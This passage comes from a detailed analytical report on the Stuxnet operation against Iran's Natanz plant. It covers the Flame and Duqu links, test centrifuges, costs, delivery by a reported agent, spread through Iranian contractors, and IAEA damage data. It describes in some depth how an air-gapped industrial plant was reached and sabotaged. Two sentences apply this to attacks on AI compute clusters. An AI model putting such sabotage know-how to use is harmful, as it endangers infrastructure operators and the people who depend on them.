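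One of Duqu's drivers, the small program that starts the rest of the malware when Windows loads, is almost identical to Stuxnet's. Symantec concluded that whoever wrote Duqu had either written Stuxnet too or had its source code, since the finished program alone would not have been enough. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet/Duqu* went further and attributed both to a single team that ran them as parallel projects on the Tilded framework.

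The known versions of Duqu probably came too late to have helped prepare Stuxnet. Their oldest driver dates from 3 November 2010, more than four months after VirusBlokAda reported Stuxnet, and the first recorded attack came in April 2011. That month, Iranian officials complained of an infection they called Stars, which may have been Duqu. The operators were still compiling new versions on 17 October 2011, three days after CrySyS Lab reported Duqu.

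Kaspersky nevertheless suspects that an earlier version of Duqu existed. It found a Tilded driver dated 20 January 2008, a year older than the one in Stuxnet, but could not tell which program had used it. Another unexplained driver, found on a computer infected with Duqu, carried the same stolen certificate as Stuxnet. These files show that the Tilded developers had other projects, at least one of which may have been a spying tool. Symantec also suspected an earlier version of Duqu but noted that nobody had recovered one from before the Stuxnet attacks.

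In 2015 Kaspersky found a successor, Duqu 2.0, on its own network. The company also linked infections to venues for the international negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme. Duqu 2.0 shows that somebody kept developing the Duqu code for espionage, but it appeared years too late to have helped Stuxnet.

### Did they scout for Stuxnet?

The evidence for Flame's role in reconnaissance is of two kinds, and the first is technical. Dark Reading's *Researchers say Flame predates Stuxnet and shares some source code* (2012) described Flame as an espionage attack that came before Stuxnet, and quoted a Kaspersky researcher who called it "a kick-starter of sorts" for the project. The code findings behind that remark show that Flame's programmers helped to build Stuxnet, but not whether anything Flame stole reached the people who wrote the payload.

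The other evidence comes from officials. On 19 June 2012 the *Washington Post* reported that the US National Security Agency, the CIA and Israel's military had developed Flame together to collect intelligence for cyber-sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, according to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. This directly supports the claim about Flame's purpose, though it does not identify any plant data that Flame supplied. Less than three weeks earlier, officials had told David Sanger of the *New York Times* that Flame was not part of Olympic Games. They said a different, small program called a beacon had mapped the plant's computers and sent back the results. Both accounts may be partly right if the same agencies ran several spying tools and different officials knew about different ones.

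Comparing the dates narrows what either program could have contributed.

| Date | Trace of Flame, Duqu or their code | Stage Stuxnet had reached |
|---|---|---|
| By 15 November 2007 | Flame's code forms part of version 0.5 | Pressure attack written |
| 20 January 2008 | Oldest known Tilded driver, purpose unknown | Speed attack not yet seen |
| 2008 | Flame's operators start registering internet domains | Speed attack not yet seen |
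| February 2009 | Programmers build the Flame module for Stuxnet | Four months before the first known version with the speed attack |
| 3 November 2010 | Oldest known Duqu driver | All known versions finished; worm already public |
| Spring 2012 | Logs show thousands of Iranian computers sending data to Flame | Nearly two years after discovery |

The popular claim is that Duqu did the reconnaissance for Stuxnet, but the known Duqu came too late for that, and Symantec presented it as reconnaissance for the next Stuxnet. Flame came early enough to have helped with the speed attack, since its operators were registering domains in 2008 and the first known Stuxnet version with that attack is from June 2009. The timing is uncertain for the pressure attack. Flame's code existed by late 2007, but the domain records do not show that it was already stealing documents in Iran then. CrySyS Lab's longer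 estimate of how long Flame had been active would allow it.

Flame could have collected screenshots, emails and AutoCAD files from Iranian engineers and their suppliers, showing the plant's layout, its purchases and the names of people worth approaching. It would have been much less useful for learning how a cascade full of gas behaves when its valves close. Flame was therefore probably one of several sources for Stuxnet's developers. The evidence that the Flame and Stuxnet teams worked together is far stronger than the evidence that files stolen by Flame were used to build Stuxnet's payload.

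Stuxnet did some reconnaissance too. The later versions sent their servers each infected computer's name and network addresses, and reported whether it had the Siemens programming software. Langner points out that this data could have revealed which contractors worked at Natanz, who their other clients were and perhaps whether Iran had undeclared nuclear sites. Version 0.5, the oldest known, only reported infections to its servers and requested new code, so it could not have stolen the schematics that Symantec's scenario required.

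### How long the work took and how quickly the data aged

The earliest dated trace of Stuxnet is the registration of version 0.5's servers on 3 November 2005. The servers all displayed the same front page, for an invented advertising agency called Media Suffix. The attackers had probably released the worm by the time it reached the scanning service, two years and 12 days after the registration. The first known infection with the speed attack came in June 2009, a little over three and a half years after the registration.

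Two years is better read as a minimum for the whole preparation than as the length of the spying. The attackers presumably had some idea of the target when they registered their servers, and they could have started collecting information well before then and continued until the code was finished. Langner's dates for the relief valves suggest that intelligence on the protection system came late, since Iran may not have settled the design until 2006. The starting date may also move again. Dark Reading's *New Twist in the Stuxnet Story* (2019) reported another newly discovered link in Stuxnet's history, nine years after the worm became public.

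Some of the information could go out of date faster than the rest. The rotor's weaknesses would last as long as Iran used the IR-1, and the Siemens functions that Stuxnet abused were also slow to change. But the names, numbers and arrangement of valves could change whenever an engineer revised the plant. In late 2007, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, Iran was still setting up and operating its first module of about 2,952 centrifuges (18 cascades of 164). The code already allowed for eight modules, so the attackers must have been relying partly on plans or guesses about halls that Iran had yet to fill.

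The attackers gave version 0.5 a way to update itself in case the plant changed. One infected USB stick could bring new code into an isolated network, where infected computers would pass it to each other. But the malware could not report back from a plant with no internet connection, so the attackers would have needed another source to learn that Iran had rearranged a cascade. Version 0.5 also stopped contacting its servers on 11 January 2009. When it stopped spreading that July, the plant data in the copy submitted in 2007 was at least 19 months old.

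## Test centrifuges, staff, time and money

Stolen plans could show the attackers how Iran had laid out Natanz, but they needed running centrifuges to find out what their code would do to a rotor. Langner argues from the malware's design that they had them. He thinks the attacks were too complex to work without thorough testing, which must have used a working IR-1 cascade containing real uranium hexafluoride, because an empty centrifuge reacts differently to changes in pressure or speed. Symantec assumed a more modest test bed, a copy of the plant's controllers and the equipment attached to them. Anyone can buy Siemens controllers, but nobody rents out uranium cascades. Attackers targeting AI compute could test their code on GPU clusters rented from cloud companies.

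### What the tests had to measure

The code of the speed attack shows which frequency it ordered, but not the speed the rotor reached. In the 2010 analysis that D'Ascanio reprints, the Institute for Science and International Security noted that the 15-minute overspeed sequence might end before the motor got to 1,410 hertz, though the speed it did reach might still wreck the rotor. The 50-minute slowdown was more doubtful, because the institute thought the frequency might fall by less than 200 hertz. The rotors would still have been turning at more than 50,000 revolutions per minute when the sequence ended, and might never have reached the critical speeds at which Langner expected some to break. The institute also didn't know whether the plant's control system would have reduced the change in speed. Tests on one centrifuge with the right motor, converter and controller could have answered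 most of these questions within hours.

The breakage rate would have been harder to find. If the attackers wanted rotors to wear out gradually, as Langner believes, they needed to know how many each run would break and how long afterwards. If a run broke one rotor in 20 on average, a trial on 20 machines would break none about 36 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 20), and the testers could wrongly conclude that the sequence was harmless. IR-1s also break in normal operation, so the testers would have needed untouched machines running alongside for comparison.

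They also had to know what the operators would see. One planner told Sanger that they expected Iran to blame "bad parts, or bad engineering, or just incompetence". For that to happen, the screens had to look normal during an attack and the wreckage had to look like the result of an ordinary failure. They could test the speed attack on separate machines, but they needed several connected stages to test the pressure attack.

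### The Libyan centrifuges

Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and its centrifuges went to the Y-12 weapons plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They were P-1s, the Pakistani model that Iran copied as the IR-1. Lewis's *On Spinning Libyan Centrifuges* gathers the public record of what happened to them. In September 2005 the plant's manager, Dennis Ruddy, told the reporter Frank Munger that Americans were measuring the parts, "setting them up and operating them". This is the firmest evidence for any of the test beds, since it comes from a named official in a position to know. But Ruddy said the purpose was to judge how close other countries were to making bomb-grade uranium, and he did not mention sabotage.

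Munger kept asking, and until August 2008 officials told him that the equipment was awaiting disposal or that nothing had changed. From May 2009 they declined to comment. In December 2009 the US Energy Department told the Libyans that any centrifuges sent to the United States no longer existed. They could have been destroyed in tests or through ordinary disposal.

According to unnamed officials in Sanger's 2012 report, the Stuxnet operation borrowed some of the Libyan machines for "destructive testing" and spread the work over several Energy Department laboratories so that even trusted staff would not work out its purpose. In these trials, the code waited for days or weeks, then changed the rotors' speed so abruptly that they broke.

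A summary by the American news organisation ProPublica describes the test machines as replicas of Iran's enrichment facilities, but Lewis estimates that the United States probably had only 20 complete P-1s, plus a stock of parts. That is about an eighth of one cascade, and the machines were split between laboratories. Either the Americans built more machines, which Lewis thinks would have required help from the European enrichment company Urenco, or they tested on something much smaller than the full cascade Langner has in mind.

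The idea of a test bed was older than the operation. In March 2004, experts assembled by the CIA in Virginia recommended a secret centre for work on the P-1 centrifuge. The *New York Times* reported the meeting in 2006 and 2011 but gave different purposes for the centre. According to the 2006 report, it was for practising how to monitor such centrifuges, and a participant said that officials had balked at the cost. According to the 2011 report, it was for studying the machines' vulnerabilities. The 2006 account deserves more weight on this point because its sources spoke before Stuxnet was publicly known. The meeting is therefore weak evidence that the United States was already planning sabotage in 2004.

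### Dimona

The claim that Israel tested the worm comes from the *New York Times* of January 2011. Computerworld's *Israel tested Stuxnet worm, says report* cites the newspaper's confidential sources as saying that Israel had set up an unknown number of P-1 centrifuges at Dimona, its secret nuclear complex, and tried Stuxnet on them and their control systems. Mail & Guardian's *Israel tested worm linked to Iran's atomic woes* (2011) adds that the tests took place over the previous two years. They would therefore have started in early 2009, in time for the speed attack that June but more than a year after somebody submitted the pressure attack to the scanning service. If the dates are right, the Dimona tests cannot explain how the attackers developed the first version.

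RANE's *The U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Alliance* (2011) says that American and British scientists failed to get the P-1 centrifuge working properly and that the Israelis managed it only with great difficulty, but its conclusions depend on the newspaper's sources being right. One expert said of the British trial that "they failed hopelessly". But Lewis quotes a book by Douglas Frantz and Catherine Collins, according to which Urenco's Dutch plant tested Libyan parts in late 2003 and found that they worked. Lewis suggests that these were two separate episodes or that the stories are muddled. Both accounts could be true, since a centrifuge built from sound parts can still be too badly balanced to spin.

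There is fairly good evidence that Americans ran some P-1s, and weaker evidence that Israelis did. The claim that either country tried Stuxnet on them rests on unnamed sources in two *New York Times* reports, and Sanger worked on both. Langner's argument from the code is independent evidence that a test bed existed, but not of where it was. The tests Sanger describes involved changes of speed, so they do not show how the attackers tested the pressure attack, which needed a connected cascade most.

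### Siemens controllers at Idaho

The same January 2011 report treated work at Idaho National Laboratory, the Energy Department's lead centre for nuclear research, as a clue. In 2008, according to Computerworld's summary, Siemens helped the laboratory's experts find vulnerabilities in Siemens control systems. Siemens also asked the US Department of Homeland Security to assess the security of PCS 7, the product family that Stuxnet attacked. The assessment was discussed at a conference in Chicago that year, so the work was not secret.

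The 2008 Idaho work is well attested, but its connection to Stuxnet is speculative. Siemens had an ordinary reason to want the work done, and the report does not establish that the findings reached Stuxnet's developers. The work came too late for the pressure attack, which already existed by November 2007. It could have helped with the speed attack, but the controller code relied on the product's normal functions, which a skilled engineer could have learned from a purchased controller.

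### Estimates of staff and money

Symantec's dossier estimated that five to ten core developers might have taken six months to build and test the worm, or two and a half to five person-years of work. The estimate belongs to the same speculative scenario as the stolen schematics. It excludes managers, quality-assurance staff and most of the preparation, which had probably begun by late 2005. The attackers also had to steal two digital certificates, which let the malware pass as legitimate drivers. Symantec thought someone might have physically entered the two companies that owned them, since their premises were close together.

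Published cost estimates differ by a factor of a hundred:

- Langner put the development cost at around 10 million dollars in late 2010. He called Stuxnet the most expensive malware in history and a military bargain, at about a third of the price he gave for a modern fighter jet.
- A Dutch news report claimed more than a billion dollars. Cluley, in *Stuxnet*, a post by a British security writer, found this hard to take seriously without an account of how anyone had calculated it.

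The estimates of 10 million and one billion dollars may not cover the same things. Ten million dollars could plausibly pay for programmers, controllers and some testing, but hardly for years of espionage, agents and several laboratories. The larger figure would have to include all of that and probably much else. Langner reported that in 2007 the US Congress had approved up to 400 million dollars for covert operations against Iran's nuclear programme. A billion dollars would be two and a half times that sum, though Israel and other American budgets could have paid part of it. Neither estimate comes with a breakdown, so one can say only that the whole operation probably cost well over 10 million dollars.

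### Slayton's comparison of attack and defence

Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of science and technology at Cornell University, asked whether Stuxnet cost the attackers more than it cost Iran. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), she argues that the balance between offense and defense exists only for a particular operation between particular opponents. Many policymakers assume that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, because a defender must fix every flaw and an attacker needs only one. Slayton subtracts the attacker's costs from the value of success to the attacker, then compares the result with the same calculation for the defender.

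She concluded that Stuxnet probably cost the United States and Israel far more than it cost Iran, and that it was relatively ineffective. Skilled labour was the main cost on both sides. The attackers needed hackers and nuclear engineers, and Iran needed system administrators. Intelligence was especially expensive for the attackers because, she argues, much of the knowledge needed to run an industrial plant passes from engineer to engineer and never reaches a computer. They therefore needed human spies, who are costly and run serious risks. She ranks the costs in her brief but gives no dollar figures.

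Iran's costs depend on what counts as defence. Security measures at an isolated plant were cheap, but cleaning up was not, if Langner was right in 2010 that removing the worm from every computer, including contractors', would take Iran about a year.

The ranking of costs may not have mattered much to either government. Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), the journal article behind the brief, estimates that each side valued success at roughly a hundred times its costs. If success is worth 100 and the attack costs 1, doubling the cost lowers the net gain only from 99 to 98. A review of the article for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, also suggested that the payoff mattered more than the comparison of costs. The comparison still helps in judging who else would pay for such an attack, because a government with less at stake than the United States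 or Israel might not.

### What a second attack would have cost

Only part of the spending could serve operations other than the attack on Natanz. The table sorts the main items by how useful each would be in a second attack on a different kind of plant.

| Item | Where else it was useful | Cost in a second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage tools such as Flame | Almost any target | Small, until someone exposed them |
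| Windows flaws and stolen certificates | Any Windows computer | High after 2010, when Microsoft began fixing the flaws and Verisign revoked the certificates |
| Methods of taking over Siemens controllers | Any plant that used them | Small |
| Valve labels, cascade layout and operating habits | Nowhere | Paid again in full for the new plant |
| Test centrifuges and knowledge of the rotor | Plants with centrifuges of Khan's design | Paid again, for different machinery |
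| Disguise of the damage | The methods, though not the false readings | Optional |

Langner and Slayton disagree about how much the reusable part matters. Langner stresses that the controller methods are general. Power stations, substations and chemical plants use similar equipment from a handful of manufacturers, so an attacker could use what they learned about one against many. He expects imitators to choose such targets, where they would not need a replica of a top-secret plant. Slayton emphasises that attackers must gather new knowledge for each physical process. They are mostly describing different attacks. Someone who wants to break standard equipment in many places can spread the cost, but someone who wants to do hidden damage to one unusual plant would have to repeat most of Stuxnet's spending on intelligence and testing.

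*More on Stuxnet*, a post on Schneier's security blog (2013), quotes Langner's estimate that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack, with most of that money spent on the pressure attack. Langner gives no calculation for that share, but it is believable because much of the pressure attack's code served to deceive the plant's operators and protection system. An attacker who did not mind the victim knowing about the attack could have skipped that work, but would still have had to learn how the machinery breaks.

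## Carrying the code into an isolated plant

The controllers at Natanz almost certainly had no link to the internet. Symantec noted that the Windows computers used to program such controllers are usually kept off the network too, so operators move files to and from them on USB sticks. An attacker could therefore reach a controller by infecting a file that an engineer would later open on a laptop used to program it. Some published accounts say an agent took the code into the plant, and others say the attackers infected engineering firms whose staff then carried it in. These accounts probably describe different versions of the worm.

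### The early version

Version 0.5 could hardly spread by itself. McDonald and colleagues found that it travelled only inside project files for Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers use to program controllers. When someone put a USB stick into an infected computer, the worm added itself to any Step 7 project archives on the stick. It also infected archives on the computer's own disk, which an engineer might then email to a colleague. When someone opened an infected project on another computer, the worm infected that computer through a flaw in Step 7. Version 0.5 used no flaws in Windows and could not infect a computer without Step 7.

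The worm was hard to notice. Langner writes that the infected file looked like a legitimate project, or at worst a pirated one, and that only its missing copyright notice and licence terms were odd. The worm did risk drawing attention by deliberately crashing each computer 20 days after installation to force a restart.

Someone also had to get the file to the right engineers. In 2013 Langner concluded from the code that the attackers must have installed the early version directly on a victim's machine, most likely a portable one, or handed it over on a USB stick. Journalists reported on a Dutch agent six years later.

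### The reported Dutch agent

*How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* (Zetter and Modderkolk, 2019) reported that the CIA and Mossad asked the Dutch intelligence service AIVD for help in 2004. The AIVD had already recruited an Iranian engineer, who got into Natanz by posing as a mechanic for a front company. He first supplied data that the developers needed and later delivered the virus. The Times of Israel attributes the story to four unnamed intelligence sources, who did not settle how he delivered it. According to SC Media's *Dutch agency recruited Iranian mole to help U.S. and Israel plant Stuxnet*, he either used a USB stick himself or infected the computer of an engineer at the plant.

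In January 2024 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* published a different version, based on a two-year investigation and interviews with dozens of people. SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware* summarises it. The newspaper named the agent as Erik van Sabben, a Dutchman who worked for a heavy transport company in Dubai, did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife. The AIVD recruited him in 2005. Aksunger (2024) says in *Dutch National Sabotaged Nuclear Facility in Iran* that he installed equipment containing the malware at Natanz in 2007. One of the newspaper's sources said the equipment was a water pump.

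Iran International treats the two reports as describing the same person, whom the 2019 report wrongly identified as Iranian. If so, the earlier sources were mistaken about something as basic as nationality, which is a reason to be careful with the smaller details in both reports.

The pump is the least convincing of these details. Langner told SecurityWeek that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet", since the worm runs on Windows computers. Installing a pump might still have given someone a pretext to hand over project files or connect a laptop, but that is a guess. Michael Hayden, who headed the CIA at the time, spoke to the newspaper but could not confirm the pump because the information was still classified.

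The Dutch authorities have added little. When a member of parliament asked a minister for his reaction to the newspaper's report, he replied in writing that the government had taken note of it (Dutch House of Representatives, *Vragen van het lid Sneller (D66) aan de Minister-President*, 2024). The parliamentary committee on the intelligence services met two ministers about the matter on 18 January 2024 and then saw no reason for further questions (Dutch House of Representatives, *Verslag van de commissie voor de Inlichtingen- en Veiligheidsdiensten over haar werkzaamheden*). The committee could have reacted that way whether the ministers had privately confirmed the story or dismissed it.

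An agent of some kind is still the best explanation for how the early version got into the plant. The reporting depends on unnamed sources, but the code supports it, because somebody had to deliver version 0.5. A delivery in 2007 would also fit the copy that reached the public scanning service that November. Wouter Scherpenisse, a doctoral student at Erasmus University Rotterdam, also said in IO+ that the first variant required physical access to the complex.

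Cyber Daily's *Dutch engineer revealed as Stuxnet agent* (2024) reports that neither van Sabben nor the AIVD knew the specifics of the operation, so he may not have known what he was carrying. A courier in that position can reveal little if caught, but he also cannot tell anyone whether the code reached the right computer.

### How the later versions spread

The 2009 and 2010 versions no longer depended on an engineer opening a project file. They could infect ordinary Windows computers and move between them until they reached one with Step 7. The table, based on the comparison by McDonald and colleagues, shows how the methods changed.

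| | Version 0.5 (by November 2007) | Version 1.001 (June 2009) | Versions 1.100 and 1.101 (March and April 2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 7 project files | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| USB sticks | Only inside project files | Windows feature that runs programs from a stick automatically | Flaw in the way Windows handles shortcut files |
| Local network | Updates between infected computers only | Shared folders, two Windows flaws and Siemens monitoring servers | The same |
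| Microsoft flaws used | None | Three | Five |

The US cyber security agency CISA counts four zero-days in its *Primary Stuxnet Advisory*. Stuxnet also used a fifth flaw, which Microsoft had already fixed and another worm, Conficker, had exploited. Others knew of two of the zero-days more than a year before Microsoft fixed them in the summer and autumn of 2010. Symantec found that other malware had used the shortcut flaw in November 2008, and that a security magazine had published the flaw in Windows printing in April 2009. The June 2009 version of Stuxnet had no signed drivers, and the first driver signed with a stolen certificate dates from January 2010.

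Langner offers two explanations for the change. The attackers may have lost the ability to infect authorised staff's computers directly, or other contractors they could not reach may have been responsible for the Centrifuge Drive System, which the speed attack targeted. Van Sabben's death might support the first explanation, but press accounts differ on when he died. The Dutch trade publication Computable dates his fatal motorcycle accident to two years after the 2007 operation, which would be shortly before or around the time the new version appeared. SecurityWeek dates it to two weeks after the attack.

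### The five engineering firms

The evidence for the contractor route comes from a log that the worm kept inside its own file. Whenever it infected a computer, it added the machine's name, network domain and address, so each recovered copy listed the computers it had passed through. Symantec used these logs to trace the infections back to ten starting points at the five organisations, but did not name the organisations. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet: Zero victims* (2014) identified the five after its researchers analysed more than 2,000 copies. The dates below are Symantec's.

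| Firm | Business | Dates of first infection |
|---|---|---|
| Foolad Technic, Isfahan | Automation for steel and power plants | 23 June 2009; 26 April 2010 |
| Behpajooh, Isfahan | Industrial automation | 28 June 2009; 23 March and 13 May 2010 |
| Neda Industrial Group | Automation for power, cement, oil and gas | 7 July 2009 |
| Control-Gostar Jahed, Tehran | Industrial control systems | 19 July 2009 (7 July according to Kaspersky) |
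| Probably Kalaye Electric | Centrifuge development and manufacture | 11 May 2010, on three computers |

Kaspersky was least sure that the last firm was Kalaye Electric, because the network was called only "Kala", which could also have meant Kala Naft, an oil company under sanctions. Kalaye Electric would have been an excellent target, since it had developed and tested the IR-1 centrifuge. Kaspersky was surprised that the attackers had not chosen it in 2009.

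The logs are good evidence of where the attackers released the worm, but weaker evidence of how it reached Natanz. None of the chains of infection that Kaspersky describes ends at the plant, and the company said in 2014 that the worm's original target was still not certain. The last step, from the firms into the plant, is inferred from the work the firms did. Langner argues that contractors were much less protected than Natanz, and that their staff would eventually carry infected laptops and USB sticks past guards who had no reason to stop them. Symantec reasoned that a worm built to spread over local networks must have started close to its final target.

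Kaspersky saw another possible motive for infecting these firms. The later versions collected information about Step 7 projects, and a company like Foolad Technic would have held plans of many large Iranian plants. At Neda and Control-Gostar Jahed, the recovered logs show no infections beyond each firm's own network. Either the worm failed to spread further or the attackers wanted only the files.

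How the worm reached the firms is also unclear. It arrived at Foolad Technic about 12 hours after the attackers compiled it, which Kaspersky thought almost ruled out a USB stick. But someone in Isfahan could have downloaded the file and copied it onto a stick there. Symantec also warned that clocks on infected computers might have been wrong. At the fifth firm, Symantec concluded that someone had put the same stick into three computers. Two of those infections are logged 17 seconds apart, which is quick for one stick, but Kaspersky also thought email was unlikely.

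### The wider outbreak

Behpajooh's second infection, in March 2010, caused most of the spread. Symantec attributes 69 per cent of the infections it traced to the March version. According to Kaspersky, the worm passed from Behpajooh on 24 April to another network, most likely that of Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker. From there it reached thousands of computers within two or three months, and by July it had infected some in Russia and Belarus.

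Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran, and saw infections from more than 40,000 internet addresses in over 155 countries. The count includes only computers that could contact the attackers' servers, so it leaves out machines on isolated networks, including any at Natanz. New reports from Iran also stopped on 22 August, and Symantec thought the most likely reason was that the country had blocked the connection. Langner notes that no information is available on how many controllers the worm infected.

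These logs conflict with the popular story, which officials also told Sanger, that the worm escaped from Natanz in the summer of 2010. In one version, an engineer's laptop caught the worm from an infected controller and released it when he went online. Langner calls this impossible, because a controller held only the payload, not the code that infects Windows. A laptop could still have caught the worm from another computer inside the plant, but Kaspersky's reconstruction traces the start of the main outbreak to Behpajooh in March 2010, before the supposed escape.

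Langner also disputes the idea that the attackers lost control of the worm. It spread only within local networks and through shared files and USB sticks, and never tried random internet addresses. Some of its settings limited it further. For example, a USB stick stopped carrying the worm after infecting three computers. Langner thinks contractors took the worm to their other clients, and remote connections between company networks then carried it abroad. He thinks the attackers expected this and watched it happen. Kaspersky instead blames errors or design flaws for the spread. The attackers may well have expected some spread, but they could hardly have predicted how much. The March and April 2010 versions were almost identical and both reached Behpajooh, yet only the March version spread widely from there. Symantec suggested that the March version may have reached a less secure department,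 or that the recovered samples were unrepresentative.

### What the attackers could not do afterwards

Stuxnet gave the attackers much less control than most spying software would have. According to Symantec, they could send version 0.5 new code but could not direct it step by step. They built it to act alone because they expected the target network to be isolated. Later versions let them run any program on an infected computer that was online, though Symantec had seen no sign that they used this ability.

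Somebody had to carry even an update into an isolated network, so the attackers could not order a change on a particular day. To find out whether an attack had worked, they would have had to wait for information from human sources, inspectors or other spying. By August 2010 they had also lost contact with infected computers in Iran that did have internet access. Langner says this was because the national telecommunications company had blocked the attackers' servers.

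The attackers could not recall the attack either. The later versions could remove the worm from a Windows computer but could not clear an infected controller. This makes Sanger's account of President Obama deciding to let the operation continue somewhat misleading. According to Langner, they could at most have stopped sending new attack code.

The attackers therefore needed people or suppliers who already had a reason to enter the isolated plant, and they needed that access again for every new version. They delivered three versions to Behpajooh in less than 11 months. Across the ten infections that Symantec traced, the median time from compiling the worm to infecting a firm was 26 days, not counting any time needed to carry it on to Natanz. To change code inside an AI cluster cut off from the internet, an attacker would have to arrange similar access. Using a single trusted courier keeps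 the operation quiet but makes it depend on one person. Stuxnet's attackers avoided that dependence by letting the worm spread through many firms, but VirusBlokAda found it within three months of the March infection at Behpajooh.

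## How much enrichment Stuxnet cost Iran

Almost every estimate of the damage at Natanz starts from the IAEA inspectors' public counts. But the estimates range from no delay to five years or more, because analysts measured different things and made different assumptions about what Iran would have done without the worm.

### What the inspectors counted

The IAEA updated its governing board on Natanz about every three months in reports titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*. The table uses those of February 2009, November 2009, February 2010, May 2010, September 2010, November 2010, February 2011 and May 2011. The first row comes from World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on Iran, Syria*, and the June 2009 row from Albright and Shire's *IAEA Report on Iran* (2009). The August 2009 row is calculated from the cascades listed in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz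 Enrichment Plant?*, a December 2010 analysis by Albright, Brannan and Walrond for the Institute for Science and International Security.

| Date | Centrifuges installed | Receiving gas | Low-enriched uranium made since February 2007 (kg) | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | about 3,800, with 2,132 more going in | about 3,800 | 839 | |
| 1 February 2009 | 5,537 | 3,936 | about 1,010 | |
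| Early June 2009 | at least 7,052 | 4,920 | 1,339 | Highest number receiving gas until 2011 |
| 12 August 2009 | about 8,300 | 4,592 | – | Two cascades out of use |
| 2 November 2009 | 8,692 | 3,936 | 1,763 | Four more cascades out of use |
| 29 January 2010 | 8,610 | 3,772 | 2,065 | Machines disconnected in 11 cascades |
| 24 May 2010 | 8,528 | 3,936 | 2,427 | |
| 28 August 2010 | up to 8,856 | 3,772 | 2,803 | |
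| 5 November 2010 | 8,426 | up to 4,816 | 3,183 | All enrichment had stopped by 16 November |
| 20 February 2011 | 53 cascades | about 5,100 | – | Number receiving gas passes the June 2009 level |
| 14 May 2011 | 53 cascades | about 5,800 | – | |

The uranium column gives the weight of uranium hexafluoride, and its dates differ from those of the machine counts by up to a few weeks. Many installed machines were idle, and others were spinning under vacuum without gas.

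Nearly all the trouble was in A26, the second module that Iran filled. The number of its 18 cascades that were enriching fell from 12 in June 2009 to ten in August and six in November, when the other 12 were spinning empty. By the end of January 2010, Iran had disconnected what the IAEA called "a number of" centrifuges in 11 of those 12 cascades. The first module, A24, barely changed.

The figure of 1,000 broken machines is Albright and colleagues' inference from the disconnected cascades, not something the IAEA reported. The agency's total of installed machines fell by only 82 between November and January, but this understates the damage. The January total equals 52 full cascades and half of another, so the agency was still counting the 11 depleted cascades as complete. Those 11 could have lost at most 1,804 machines. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Supplement to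 Iran’s Gas Centrifuge Program* left them out and arrived at 6,724 centrifuges on the same date. The agency's count for November 2010 is more informative. The 54 cascades should have held 8,916 machines but held 8,426, so about 490 places were empty.

Iran was also removing machines from two cascades in the third module, A28. The inspectors had never recorded any of that module's cascades under vacuum or receiving gas. Both of Stuxnet's attacks needed running machines, so the worm is unlikely to have broken these. Iran may have been taking them as spares.

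### How many failures were unusual

Officials close to the IAEA told the institute that up to ten per cent of IR-1s could fail in an ordinary year. In November 2009 the two modules in use held 5,904 spinning machines, so ordinary wear might have broken about 590 a year, or 140 in the 88 days between the November and January counts. If all 1,000 failed in those 88 days, ordinary wear leaves roughly 860 failures unexplained. If they had been failing since June, it could account for nearly 400, leaving about 600 unexplained. Iran could also have replaced broken machines in the working cascades without the inspectors noticing, in which case the true number of failures would be higher.

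The timing of Iran's losses fits Stuxnet reasonably well. The worst came between November 2009 and January 2010, five to seven months after the attackers released the first known version with the speed attack. The start of the decline fits less easily, because two cascades had already stopped enriching by 12 August, 51 days after the attackers compiled that version. For the speed attack to have caused those stoppages, the worm would have had to reach a controller within about 38 days, since it waited 13 days before attacking. That is possible, and the older pressure attack may still have been active, but the first stoppages could equally have been ordinary trouble.

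Albright and colleagues considered two other explanations. Iran might have made or assembled the A26 machines badly, but it would be odd for the second module to be worse than the first, and poor workmanship does not explain why the machines ran for months before failing. Or the A24 machines might have been made with better parts from A. Q. Khan's network, and A26 might have been the first module with Iranian parts. The institute found no evidence that Khan had supplied the thousands of machines this would have required.

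It also found no confirmation that Natanz used either of the two makes of frequency converter that Stuxnet looked for. Iran had bought converters from several countries, including Germany and Turkey, and had never shown the IAEA which ones it installed. If A24 used some other make, that could explain why the module looked healthy. Without knowing the makes, nobody outside Iran can say how many controllers the worm could have attacked.

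### Enriched uranium

The evidence about output is better than the evidence about breakages, because inspectors measure the uranium in an annual inventory but do not examine broken rotors. Iran made 969 kilograms of low-enriched uranium between the inventories of November 2008 and November 2009, or about 80 a month, and 1,327 kilograms between those of November 2009 and October 2010, or about 123 a month. By the counts in the table, an average of about 4,300 centrifuges were receiving gas in the first period and about 3,900 in the second, so output per machine rose by roughly 70 per cent.

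The Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Iran Report* put output at 117 kilograms a month in the winter of 2009–10 and 120 the following spring, just after Iran had taken out many A26 machines. This increase is evidence against the view that Stuxnet crippled the plant.

Albright and colleagues noted that the plant still produced far less than its centrifuges could in theory, and that after February 2010 Iran used more gas for each kilogram of product, which might mean the machines were separating poorly. IAEA figures also show higher gas use in the spring, at about 10.8 kilograms per kilogram of product, against 9.8 in the winter. Over the longer periods between inventories, however, gas use fell from 11.5 to 10.2 kilograms per kilogram of product.

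The rise may mean that Iran's engineers learned to run the plant better and that Stuxnet's effect was too small to cancel the gain. Or the earlier output may have been abnormally low because the pressure attack was already under way, as the Institute for Science and International Security thinks it apparently was by late 2007. If so, the record has no baseline from before the attack, and 2008 is a poor guide to how the plant would have performed without sabotage.

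### The published estimates

The estimates below run from the longest delay to the shortest.

- Five years or more. Kaspersky said Stuxnet might have set back Iran's progress towards a nuclear weapon by this much, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*. The magazine reports no method. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, says the first estimates were three to five years and later ones a matter of months.
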